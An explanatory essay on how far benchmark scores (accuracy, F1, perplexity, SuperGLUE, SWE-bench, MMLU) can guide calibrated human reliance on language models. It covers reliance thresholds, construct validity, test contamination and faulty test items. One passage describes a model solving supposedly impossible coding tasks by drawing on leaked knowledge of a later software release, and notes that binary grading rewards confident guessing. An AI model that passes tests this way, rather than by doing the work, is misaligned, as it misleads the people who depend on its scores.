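# How far benchmark scores can guide human reliance on general-purpose language models

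## What does it mean to rely on a language model the right amount?

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. People use the same model to draft letters, write software, translate and answer medical questions. Developers and outside testers publish scores for these models, such as the share of exam questions a model answered correctly or its rank on a public leaderboard. Users look to these scores when deciding whether to act on a model's output, although the test questions seldom come from their own work.

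Suppose a clerk in a city housing office has a model summarize a tenant's four-page complaint in one paragraph. She can forward the summary to the repairs team unchecked, compare it with the complaint first, or ignore it and write her own. If the summary is accurate, forwarding it saves her ten minutes. If it omits the broken boiler mentioned on page three, the office will spend an hour and a half correcting the mistake.

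### Trust and reliance

Reliance here means acting on a model's output, while trust is an attitude towards the model. The distinction goes back to research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. On this account, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

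People can also rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also separates trust from reliance for present-day AI advisers, and cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite their reservations about the system.

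A survey of how much people trust a model is weak evidence about how they will use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so self-reports account for about 18% of the variation in how readily they followed them. The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues also found a gap between trust and behaviour. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing a classifier's verdict. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. When people were wrong at first and the classifier was right, those who saw highlighting switched to the correct verdict 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the others (a borderline result, p = 0.05). Yet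 the two groups' average trust ratings on a seven-point scale were nearly the same, at 4.40 and 4.45.

A person's reliance on a language model is calibrated when they act on its output as much as its real success rate on the task warrants. Acting on it more than that is over-reliance, and acting on it less is under-reliance. Lee and See give examples of both from older machines. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system in control for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

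### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See also named three properties of trust that fits a machine. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the machine can do. (This differs from confidence calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.) Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability; it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or occasion rather than to the system as a whole.

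Suppose that of every 100 complaints the clerk receives, 90 are short and 10 are long and tangled. The model summarises 98% of the short ones correctly and 68% of the long ones, or 95% overall. A clerk who expects 95 good summaries in 100 has well-calibrated trust in the model overall. But if she is equally confident about the long complaints, her trust lacks resolution and specificity, and she will forward bad summaries of the complaints the model is most likely to get wrong. For her trust to be specific over time, it should also change when the model's capability does, for instance if the office starts to receive unfamiliar kinds of complaints.

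### The reliance threshold

To decide how accurate the model must be before she relies on it, the clerk still needs to weigh what she gains from a right answer against what she loses from a wrong one.

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Let B be the gain from acting on a right answer and C the loss from acting on a wrong one, both measured against not using the model at all. On average, acting on the answer brings p × B − (1 − p) × C, and not using the model brings zero. Relying therefore pays when

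p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. The clerk gains ten minutes from a good summary and loses ninety from a bad one, so B = 1 and C = 9 in units of ten minutes, and the threshold is 9/10, or 90%. At a success rate of 95%, a hundred unchecked summaries save her 950 minutes and lose her 450. At 85%, they save her 850 minutes and lose her 1,350, so she would be better off not using them.

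Medicine uses the same rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Their version, 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient, is algebraically identical. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the threshold and derives the penalty for a mistake. It proposes exams that tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, give one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, which matches the clerk's case.

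The threshold is easy to calculate, but its inputs are hard to estimate. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction models, notes that the ratio of loss to gain is typically subjective and varies among clinicians and patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its answers looked implausibly far from what they did in practice. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model left out differences in how people value benefits and harms. C is also an average over all the wrong answers, so rare disasters can raise it substantially. If one in every hundred bad summaries lost the office 9,000 minutes instead of 90, C would roughly double and the clerk's threshold would rise from 90% to nearly 95%.

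The threshold comes from comparing unchecked use with no use, but the clerk could also check each summary. At a 95% success rate, forwarding summaries unchecked saves her five minutes per complaint on average. If a three-minute check caught every error, checking each summary and discarding the bad ones would save her six and a half minutes.

The threshold also shows how much time resolution can save. If the clerk forwards all 100 summaries, she saves a net 500 minutes. If she forwards only the 90 short ones, she saves 720, because the long ones, at 68%, fall far below the threshold and forwarding them loses her 220 minutes. If she forwards 90 picked at random, she relies on the model exactly as often as she should but can expect to save only 450 minutes.

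Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this separation into their definitions. They measure reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, and they call the level appropriate when it matches that of a rational decision-maker maximising expected payoff. They then divide the shortfall from that decision-maker's payoff into the loss from relying too often or too seldom and the loss from relying on the wrong occasions. The clerk who forwards everything loses by relying too often, while the clerk who picks at random loses only by relying on the wrong occasions.

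Guo and colleagues criticize a more common definition, under which appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. This definition judges decisions in hindsight. If a clerk forwards a short summary that had a 98% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, she has over-relied by this definition, even though she chose well. Guo and colleagues point out that the definition also leads to a contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little, but by the hindsight measure most of their losses came from accepting bad advice.

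### What a benchmark is

The clerk needs p, the success rate on housing complaints, but the figure she can look up is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a reference answer or checking procedure for each. It also includes a metric that turns the model's outputs into numbers, which are usually averaged over the items. Accuracy, the share of items the model gets right, is a common metric; F1 and perplexity are others. The reference answers serve as the ground truth, the agreed correct answers against which outputs are scored. A general benchmark is a public test, or a suite of them, meant to measure ability across many uses.

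*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes how ten popular benchmarks are scored. GPQA and MMLU-Pro use multiple-choice questions. In SWE-bench, the model writes a software patch, which passes or fails a set of automatic tests. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A language model does the grading in four of the ten, so a confident wrong answer may occasionally earn credit.

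Right-or-wrong scoring gives a wrong answer the same score as a blank. This amounts to setting C at zero, which makes the threshold zero too, so any guess is worth making. The clerk's C is nine. Suppose two models each get 85 summaries in 100 right. The first gets the remaining 15 wrong, and the second gets five wrong and declines to answer ten. Their accuracy is identical, but forwarding everything from the first would lose the clerk 500 minutes, while forwarding everything from the second would save her 400.

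A deeper difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to match. A score estimates p directly when the test items are a fair sample of the deployment distribution, the mix of cases a model meets in use. The classifier in the hotel-review experiment had one job, and its 86% accuracy was measured on hotel reviews. But Schemmer and colleagues wanted to see how people handled bad advice, so they chose sixteen reviews on which the classifier was right exactly half the time. A participant who expected it to be right 86% of the time would have over-relied badly. A language model serves the clerk, a programmer and a student of chemistry, each with a different mix of cases, and a test of multiple-choice science questions includes none of the clerk's. Matching the test to the use requires task-specific validation, which means testing the model on cases drawn from the task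 and scoring its answers by that task's own standard.

### Three decisions

How much the mismatch matters depends on what the clerk, or her office, is deciding.

If the office is choosing between models, only their ranking matters. Suppose one scores 88% on a general benchmark and another scores 84%. Even if both scores were ten points too high for housing complaints, the office would still choose correctly as long as the model with the higher score was also better at handling complaints.

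Deciding whether to use a model for the task at all requires knowing how accurate it is on that task, which a leaderboard rank does not show. If complaint summaries must be right at least 90% of the time to be sent unchecked, a model that is right 88% of the time should not send them unchecked, however many other models it outperforms.

An average score isn't enough to decide whether to accept a particular answer. It is the same for every answer, so it can't separate the short complaints from the long ones. Whether a person can tell which answers to accept depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Following earlier work on automation, Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic errors, which do. The errors on the clerk's long complaints are systematic. If every error is random, a person who cares only about performance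 should always follow the AI when it is better than they are on average and never follow it when it is worse. If some errors are systematic, a person who spots the pattern can do better than either rule.

### How researchers measure reliance

Experiments can show, up to a point, how well people make these decisions, but researchers do not agree on what to count. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and found three approaches. Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, measuring whether the final decision followed correct advice and departed from incorrect advice. Another ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, also recording the person's decision before the advice and counting only cases where that decision differed from the advice. Two took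 a dominance view, classifying outcomes by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. In most of the studies, people decided once alone and again after the advice. Four of the eight possible sequences are classified as follows.

| Person's first decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
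| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Under one set of definitions, a person who drops a wrong answer for correct advice has relied appropriately, while under another they have over-relied, though to their benefit. The traditional count of over-reliance includes people who were wrong before the advice and stay wrong after it, but the appropriateness count leaves them out. Readers therefore cannot compare over-reliance rates from different studies until they know which cases each rate includes.

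The appropriateness view uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. In the hotel-review experiment, people without highlighting had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. They were fairly good at resisting bad advice but poor at taking good advice, and a single figure would not show that difference.

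A single reliance score can also rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. When most advice is correct, people who simply follow more of it will score higher. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ measurably between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong, so the results gave no sign that people had become more discerning. The most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, used in 16 of the 22 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision, which has the same problem.

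The experiments also differ from the clerk's work. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, many of them crowd workers on tasks outside their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer, and people could accept or reject the AI's answer. The clerk, by contrast, can keep two sentences of a complaint summary and rewrite another, and a colleague may reasonably disagree with her about whether a missing detail makes the whole summary wrong. Raees and Papangelis list measures of reliance on generated text among the gaps that researchers have barely begun to address.

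## What do accuracy, F1 and perplexity say about a particular task?

Accuracy, F1 and perplexity are precise calculations, but each leaves out information the clerk would need to infer p, the model's success rate on housing complaints.

### Accuracy and the mix of cases

When test items fall into groups, accuracy (the share of items a model gets right) works out as a weighted average:

accuracy = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + …

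Here a₁ is the model's accuracy on one group of items and w₁ is that group's share of the test, and so on for the other groups. Only the a's depend on the model, because whoever put the test together sets the w's.

If a model gets 95% of easy cases right and 40% of hard ones, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84% on a test with 80% easy cases. In a job where only 30% of the cases are easy, it is right 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5% of the time. If a right answer gains one unit and a wrong one loses three, the reliance threshold is 75%. A user who went by the published 84% would expect to gain 36 units per hundred answers but would lose 74.

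A user who knows the model's accuracy on each group can calculate the overall accuracy for their own mix, provided that the hard cases in the job resemble those on the test. The 84% alone isn't enough, because a model that gets 84% of both groups right has the same test score, and its accuracy wouldn't change in the new job.

Accuracy also carries sampling error, with a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n) on n items. Earlier the office chose between models that scored 88% and 84%. If each had answered its own set of 500 questions, a gap of that size would turn up by chance about seven times in a hundred between two equally good models. (When both answer the same questions, the uncertainty is usually smaller.)

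### F1 and rare cases

Researchers often turn to F1 when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose the housing office has a model flag complaints that need an emergency repair. Precision is the share of flagged complaints that really are emergencies. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of emergencies that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

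TP is the number of emergencies the model flags, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of emergencies it misses. The formula omits complaints that the model correctly leaves unflagged.

Let the model have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9, so that it flags 90% of the emergencies and leaves 90% of the other complaints alone. In 1,000 complaints, its results depend on how many are emergencies:

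| | 500 emergencies | 50 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged (TP) | 450 | 45 |
| Emergencies missed (FN) | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms (FP) | 50 | 95 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 32% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

F1 falls by almost half, although the model handles each kind of complaint exactly as well as before. The false alarms now come from 950 ordinary complaints instead of 500, and they outnumber the real emergencies two to one. Accuracy stays at 90%, but when 5% of complaints are emergencies, a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of zero.

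Even an F1 score from the right mix of cases is not the probability that the clerk needs. With 50 emergencies in 1,000 cases, the F1 score is 0.47, but a flag is right 32% of the time and the absence of a flag is right 99.4% of the time. The clerk needs both percentages because acting on a flag and acting on its absence are separate decisions with different losses.

F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, so a model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 gets the same score, 0.72, as a model with those figures reversed. An office that pays for an engineer's visit at every flag would prefer the first model, but one worried about missing gas leaks would prefer the second. The score also depends on which class the tester names as positive. If "not an emergency" is the positive class, the results in the right-hand column give an F1 of 0.94.

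### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that already exists. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The expression inside the brackets is the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking among 20 equally likely tokens. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a reduction in perplexity from 21.6 to 19.5 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next token from 4.6% to 5.1%.

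Perplexity is based on the average surprise per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Two models might assign the same probability to a passage, with a total surprise of 300 natural-log units. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is exp(300/100), or about 20. If the other's cuts it into 130, its perplexity is exp(300/130), or about 10, even though the two models predict the passage equally well. Comparing perplexities makes sense only for models with the same tokenizer on the same text, or after converting to a unit such as surprise per character.

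Perplexity does not measure whether an answer is useful, because it gives every token equal weight. Two models might assign the same probability to every token in a correct 40-token summary of the tenant's complaint except "broken", which describes the boiler. The first model gives "broken" a probability of 0.6, while the second gives it 0.3 and gives "working" 0.6. If the first model's perplexity is 10.00, the second's is 10.17. Yet if the second model wrote the most likely word, it would report a working boiler, and the repairs team would not come.

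### SuperGLUE and the human baseline

To measure general ability with a single number, researchers average scores over many tasks. The best-documented example is SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, which was a set of nine English language-understanding tasks with one overall score. By July 2019, a little over a year after GLUE's release, the best system scored 88.4 on it, against an estimated 87.1 for people without special training. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) offered a harder set of eight tasks.

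They chose the tasks from about 30 proposals, and their criteria affect what the score can mean. Most college-educated English speakers had to be able to do each task, so they excluded anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. Each task also needed an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgment, which ruled out some text-generation tasks. In all eight remaining tasks, the system picks or classifies an answer, and it never has to write a summary.

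The overall score is a plain average of the eight tasks, because Wang and colleagues had no fair way to decide how much each should count. They also reported that a program that always gave the most common answer averaged 47.1. On MultiRC, a reading task, this program had an F1 of 61.1 but got the full set of answers right for only 0.3% of the questions. On a test of what pronouns refer to, it scored 65.1%, higher than the 64.3% scored by BERT, then a leading language model.

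In the paper that launched SuperGLUE, the best system averaged 71.5 and people averaged 89.8. The gap closed in about a year and a half, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to be hard to close. A single DeBERTa model reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and a combination of several reached 90.3 by 6 January 2021. Microsoft, which built DeBERTa, announced that the model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE. Pengcheng He and colleagues concluded more carefully that it was by no means at the human level of language understanding.

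The task scores behind the single model's 89.9 give a more mixed picture than the headline. For a task with two metrics, the figure below is their mean, as in the official average.

| Task | What the system must do | DeBERTa | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | Judge whether a writer is committed to a claim | 96.1 | 97.4 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 96.8 | 100.0 |
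| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer about a paragraph | 76.0 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news story | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text follows from another | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense twice | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 95.9 | 100.0 |

People scored higher than the model on five of the eight tasks. The model had the higher average because of its nine-point lead on MultiRC, and without that task people would have led by 93.1 to 91.9. The human score on MultiRC is also the least reliable, since it comes from a smaller version of the test set than the model's score does. One more mistake on the 146-question pronoun test would have lowered the model's average by 0.086 points, nearly its entire lead.

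Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human baselines task by task in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* Systems answered the full test sets, while people usually answered only a sample, which for BoolQ was about 3% of the questions. The workers on ReCoRD earned $3.60 an hour, and nobody reported what the MultiRC annotators earned. Some reference answers are wrong. For example, one passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key marks "true" when asked whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A system can match wrong answers like this by picking up accidental patterns in the training examples, whereas a careful reader will not match them. Other choices helped the human baseline. For most tasks it was a majority vote, often of five workers, which should beat a typical individual.

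A larger problem with using the score as a guide to a general-purpose model is that the record scores belonged to systems with extra training on SuperGLUE's tasks. Declerck and colleagues compared them with results for ChatGPT, which had no such training. ChatGPT scored 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gives 50, and 64.6 on WiC, well below both the specialised systems and the human estimates. So in 2023 the leaderboard favoured systems that few people could have used to draft a letter over ChatGPT, which millions were using.

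SuperGLUE did show that a method could learn each of eight quite different English tasks to a high standard, and that the methods were improving fast. The trouble came from treating success on a varied set of tasks as evidence of a general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises this inference and describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE became the field's accepted marker of progress in language understanding as a whole.

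### Construct validity

Inferring an ability from a score depends on construct validity, the degree to which the score is evidence about the ability it is said to measure. This differs from criterion validity, the degree to which a score predicts an outside result such as success in a job. Every benchmark has an ability it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that ability, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly.

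A benchmark may not measure the ability a task needs, and the mismatch can be easy to miss. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so the examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do with large, awkward numbers, which are hard for language models.

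Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how often their creators had considered such links. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained certain keywords, and used a language model to narrow those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these, discarded some more, and answered a fixed list of questions about each remaining benchmark.

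Some of what they found:

- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, which comes to about 37% of all the benchmarks.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Far more used exam-style questions or invented exercises.
- 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
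- 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The 16.0% matters most to people reading a leaderboard. Without an error range, they can't quickly tell a real lead from a gap like the one between 88% and 84% above.

The review has weaknesses too. The experts read 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few points in these percentages mean little. The language model that screened papers for the review had an F1 of 84% when checked against 50 papers that people had labelled. With that score, it could have missed anywhere from none to 28% of the eligible papers, and the experts could not recover any it missed. The papers end in 2024, so the review cannot show whether benchmark design has improved since. It also counts every benchmark once, however often it is cited.

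### Contamination

Even a well-designed test stops measuring ability if the model has seen the answers. Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training text. SuperGLUE kept its test answers private and limited each user to six submissions a month. Many later benchmarks are fully public, and their questions have spread across the web.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and, for 13.8% of them, found a substantial part of the wording together with the correct answer. They estimated that contamination had raised scores by about four percentage points. They calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed 0.4, without comparing scores on the flagged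 questions with scores on the rest, so the estimate depends on the choice of 0.4. The figures for single subjects are weaker still, since the 66.7% for philosophy is six questions out of nine.

In another experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions so that the key terms appeared only indirectly, and six models answered both versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points in the results by model but 11.5 points in the results by subject, although both averages should cover the same answers. Two models lost 14.6 points each, while GPT-4o lost nothing. The fall could mean that models had memorised the original questions or, more simply, that indirect wording makes a question harder. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because of a fault in how the answers were collected.

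In the paper, 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorisation. Much of that figure comes from a test in which the model fills in a word missing from the question, which a good language model can often do from context. Better evidence is that five of the six models could reproduce a hidden wrong option word for word in 13% to 21% of cases. This is hard to do without having seen the question, though some wrong options are guessable. Some contamination of MMLU is therefore very likely, but its effect on scores remains unsettled. All six models are also much less capable than those in use in late 2026.

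The evidence from coding tests is more direct. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported fault in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes probing three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for traces of the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original human-written fix or of the task description. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number, and it included the line numbers of the change. OpenAI gives examples but does not estimate how many points such knowledge adds. However, verbatim recall of a fix leaves little doubt that the model was trained on it.

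### Faulty items

OpenAI's post also reports an audit of the tests. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers screen each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, and keeping 500. In 2026 it went back to 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

The most common fault was that tests required details missing from the task description. In one task, the hidden tests call a function named get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a function by another name fails. In other tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

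The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks in the audit. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up six points in six months, so there was little room left for honest improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. In one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a later release of the software, which contained the detail that the tests required. Faulty tests lower the published score and contamination raises it, so the two effects partly cancel.

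OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, and later in 2026 it audited that set too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the full set), and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

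Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro can raise a model's score. The engineers named tests that check too little, which an incomplete fix can pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Code can also pass thorough tests and still be unfit for use. The best models had passed 80.3% of tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of that score, so at least ten must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may reflect good work, but readers cannot tell which from the score.

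OpenAI competes on these leaderboards and has an interest in which tests people use. But readers don't have to take its case on trust, because it published specific tasks that others can inspect, and its second audit counted against its own earlier advice.

### Can a flawed test still rank models?

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably reply that a fault affecting every model equally doesn't change their ranking, as in the office's choice between two models. If one model solves 90% of sound tasks and another 80%, and 16.4% of the test is impossible for both, they score 75.2% and 66.9%. Both scores are far below the models' success rates on sound tasks, but the better model still ranks first. OpenAI itself says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, even with its faulty tasks.

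The rewording experiment by Reddy and Karmakar gives the reply some support, though the paper doesn't point this out. When the questions were reworded indirectly, the six models ranked in the same order as on the originals, although the gap between the top model and GPT-4o shrank from 24.5 points to 9.4. With a plainer rewording, GPT-4o moved up from fourth place to second. GPT-4o had written the new versions, which may have helped it, and with only 100 questions a difference of a few points could be chance. They also cite an earlier effort to rebuild MMLU without contaminated questions, which changed both the scores and the rankings.

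*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averaged several benchmarks. It used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying abilities behind many test answers, and found one general ability common to all the benchmarks and a narrower one for each. The general ability rose very consistently with model size, with a reliability of 0.97 on a scale that runs to 1, compared with 0.53 for the raw scores. The leaderboard therefore contains a stable signal, but the published averages are a much noisier measure of it.

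Hardy and colleagues also found that about 9% of the variation relevant to rank was associated with who submitted the model, more than with its architecture. The defenders' reply does not cover this kind of fault, because the fault affects some models more than others. Contamination also affects models unequally, since a developer who trained on the test questions gains an advantage over one who filtered them out. The reply is strongest for wide gaps between models built and tested in similar ways, and weakest for the narrow leads at the top of a table.

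Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether a model is accurate enough to use. The model above that scored 75.2% was right on 90% of the sound tasks, so a programmer with a reliance threshold of 80% would have wrongly rejected it. A contaminated test would lead to the opposite mistake, accepting a model that falls below the threshold.

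## How far do general scores predict results on an untested task?

The housing office has no results for complaint summaries, but it can look up dozens of public scores for any well-known model. Even flawed scores would help if they predicted success at the office's task, a property called criterion validity. Researchers have found that public scores predict one another well across many models. The scores are much worse at predicting how a single model's performance varies from task to task, or how models perform on tasks that seldom appear on leaderboards.

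### Predicting a scorecard from five scores

Developers now publish results on 40 or more benchmarks when they release a model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, asked how many of those tests anyone needs to run. They built a table of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and software tool use. The table contains 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%), and their method, BenchPress, estimates the rest.

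BenchPress uses matrix completion, a technique film services use to predict how a viewer would rate a film they haven't seen. It works in five steps.

1. Stretch the percentages. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, so it should count for more than going from 50% to 55%. BenchPress replaces each score s with ln(s / (100 − s)), which makes the first gap nearly four times as wide as the second.
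2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale. For each benchmark, subtract the average over all models with a known score and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Estimate how far the model generally stands above or below the others, using the scores it does have.
4. Add a correction for strengths and weaknesses that a general level misses. Every model gets two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and every benchmark gets two, v₁ and v₂. The correction is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. To find these numbers, the program holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and solves for the models' numbers that best fit the known scores. It then holds the models' numbers fixed and solves for the benchmarks', and keeps alternating. A penalty on large numbers stops it from fitting accidents in the data.
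5. Reverse the first two steps to get a percentage.

Suppose a new model scores 0.7 standard deviations above average on the tests it has taken, and the correction for a benchmark it hasn't taken is 0.3. BenchPress then predicts a score 1.0 standard deviation above that benchmark's average. If the average corresponds to 60% and the standard deviation on the stretched scale is 0.8, the predicted score is 77%. The 60% and the 0.8 both come from other models' scores on the same benchmark.

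To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. They also looked for a small set of tests to predict the others and chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. From those five, BenchPress predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. With a set that costs less to run, the median error was 4.55 points.

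The 3.93 figure is somewhat optimistic, because the five tests were chosen using the same table of scores that was then predicted. In a harder trial, scores for 27 newly released models were predicted using only data from before each model's release. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.83 points. This is still impressive, given that rerunning the same test can move a score by one to three points and switching testing software can move it by more than five.

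A median error also means that half of the errors are larger, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median partly because a few of the misses were very large. For an office with a threshold of 90%, a predicted score of 92% would settle very little, while a prediction of 70% would be a good reason to look elsewhere. What BenchPress predicts, moreover, is the score that would turn up in the public record, which may differ from the result of a controlled test. Many of the scores in the table come from the models' own developers, who have reason to present them favourably. (The paper puts their share at about half in one place and about four-fifths in another.)

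Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden scores best when they used two numbers per model, and their predictions got worse when they allowed more. In blocks of the table with no gaps, two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models. That finding is weaker than it sounds because the blocks are small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so the top two factors must explain at least 40% of the variation among them even if the scores are random.

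The first factor looks like general ability. All 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction, and recent leading models score highest on it, while small or old models score lowest. The second factor separates coding and handling long documents from competition mathematics and searching the web.

### Do different benchmarks rank models alike?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, measured agreement between benchmarks more directly. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and averages 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's write-up is careless with these figures. At one point it gives the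 number of benchmarks as 15, and at another it swaps the 0.79 and the 0.68.)

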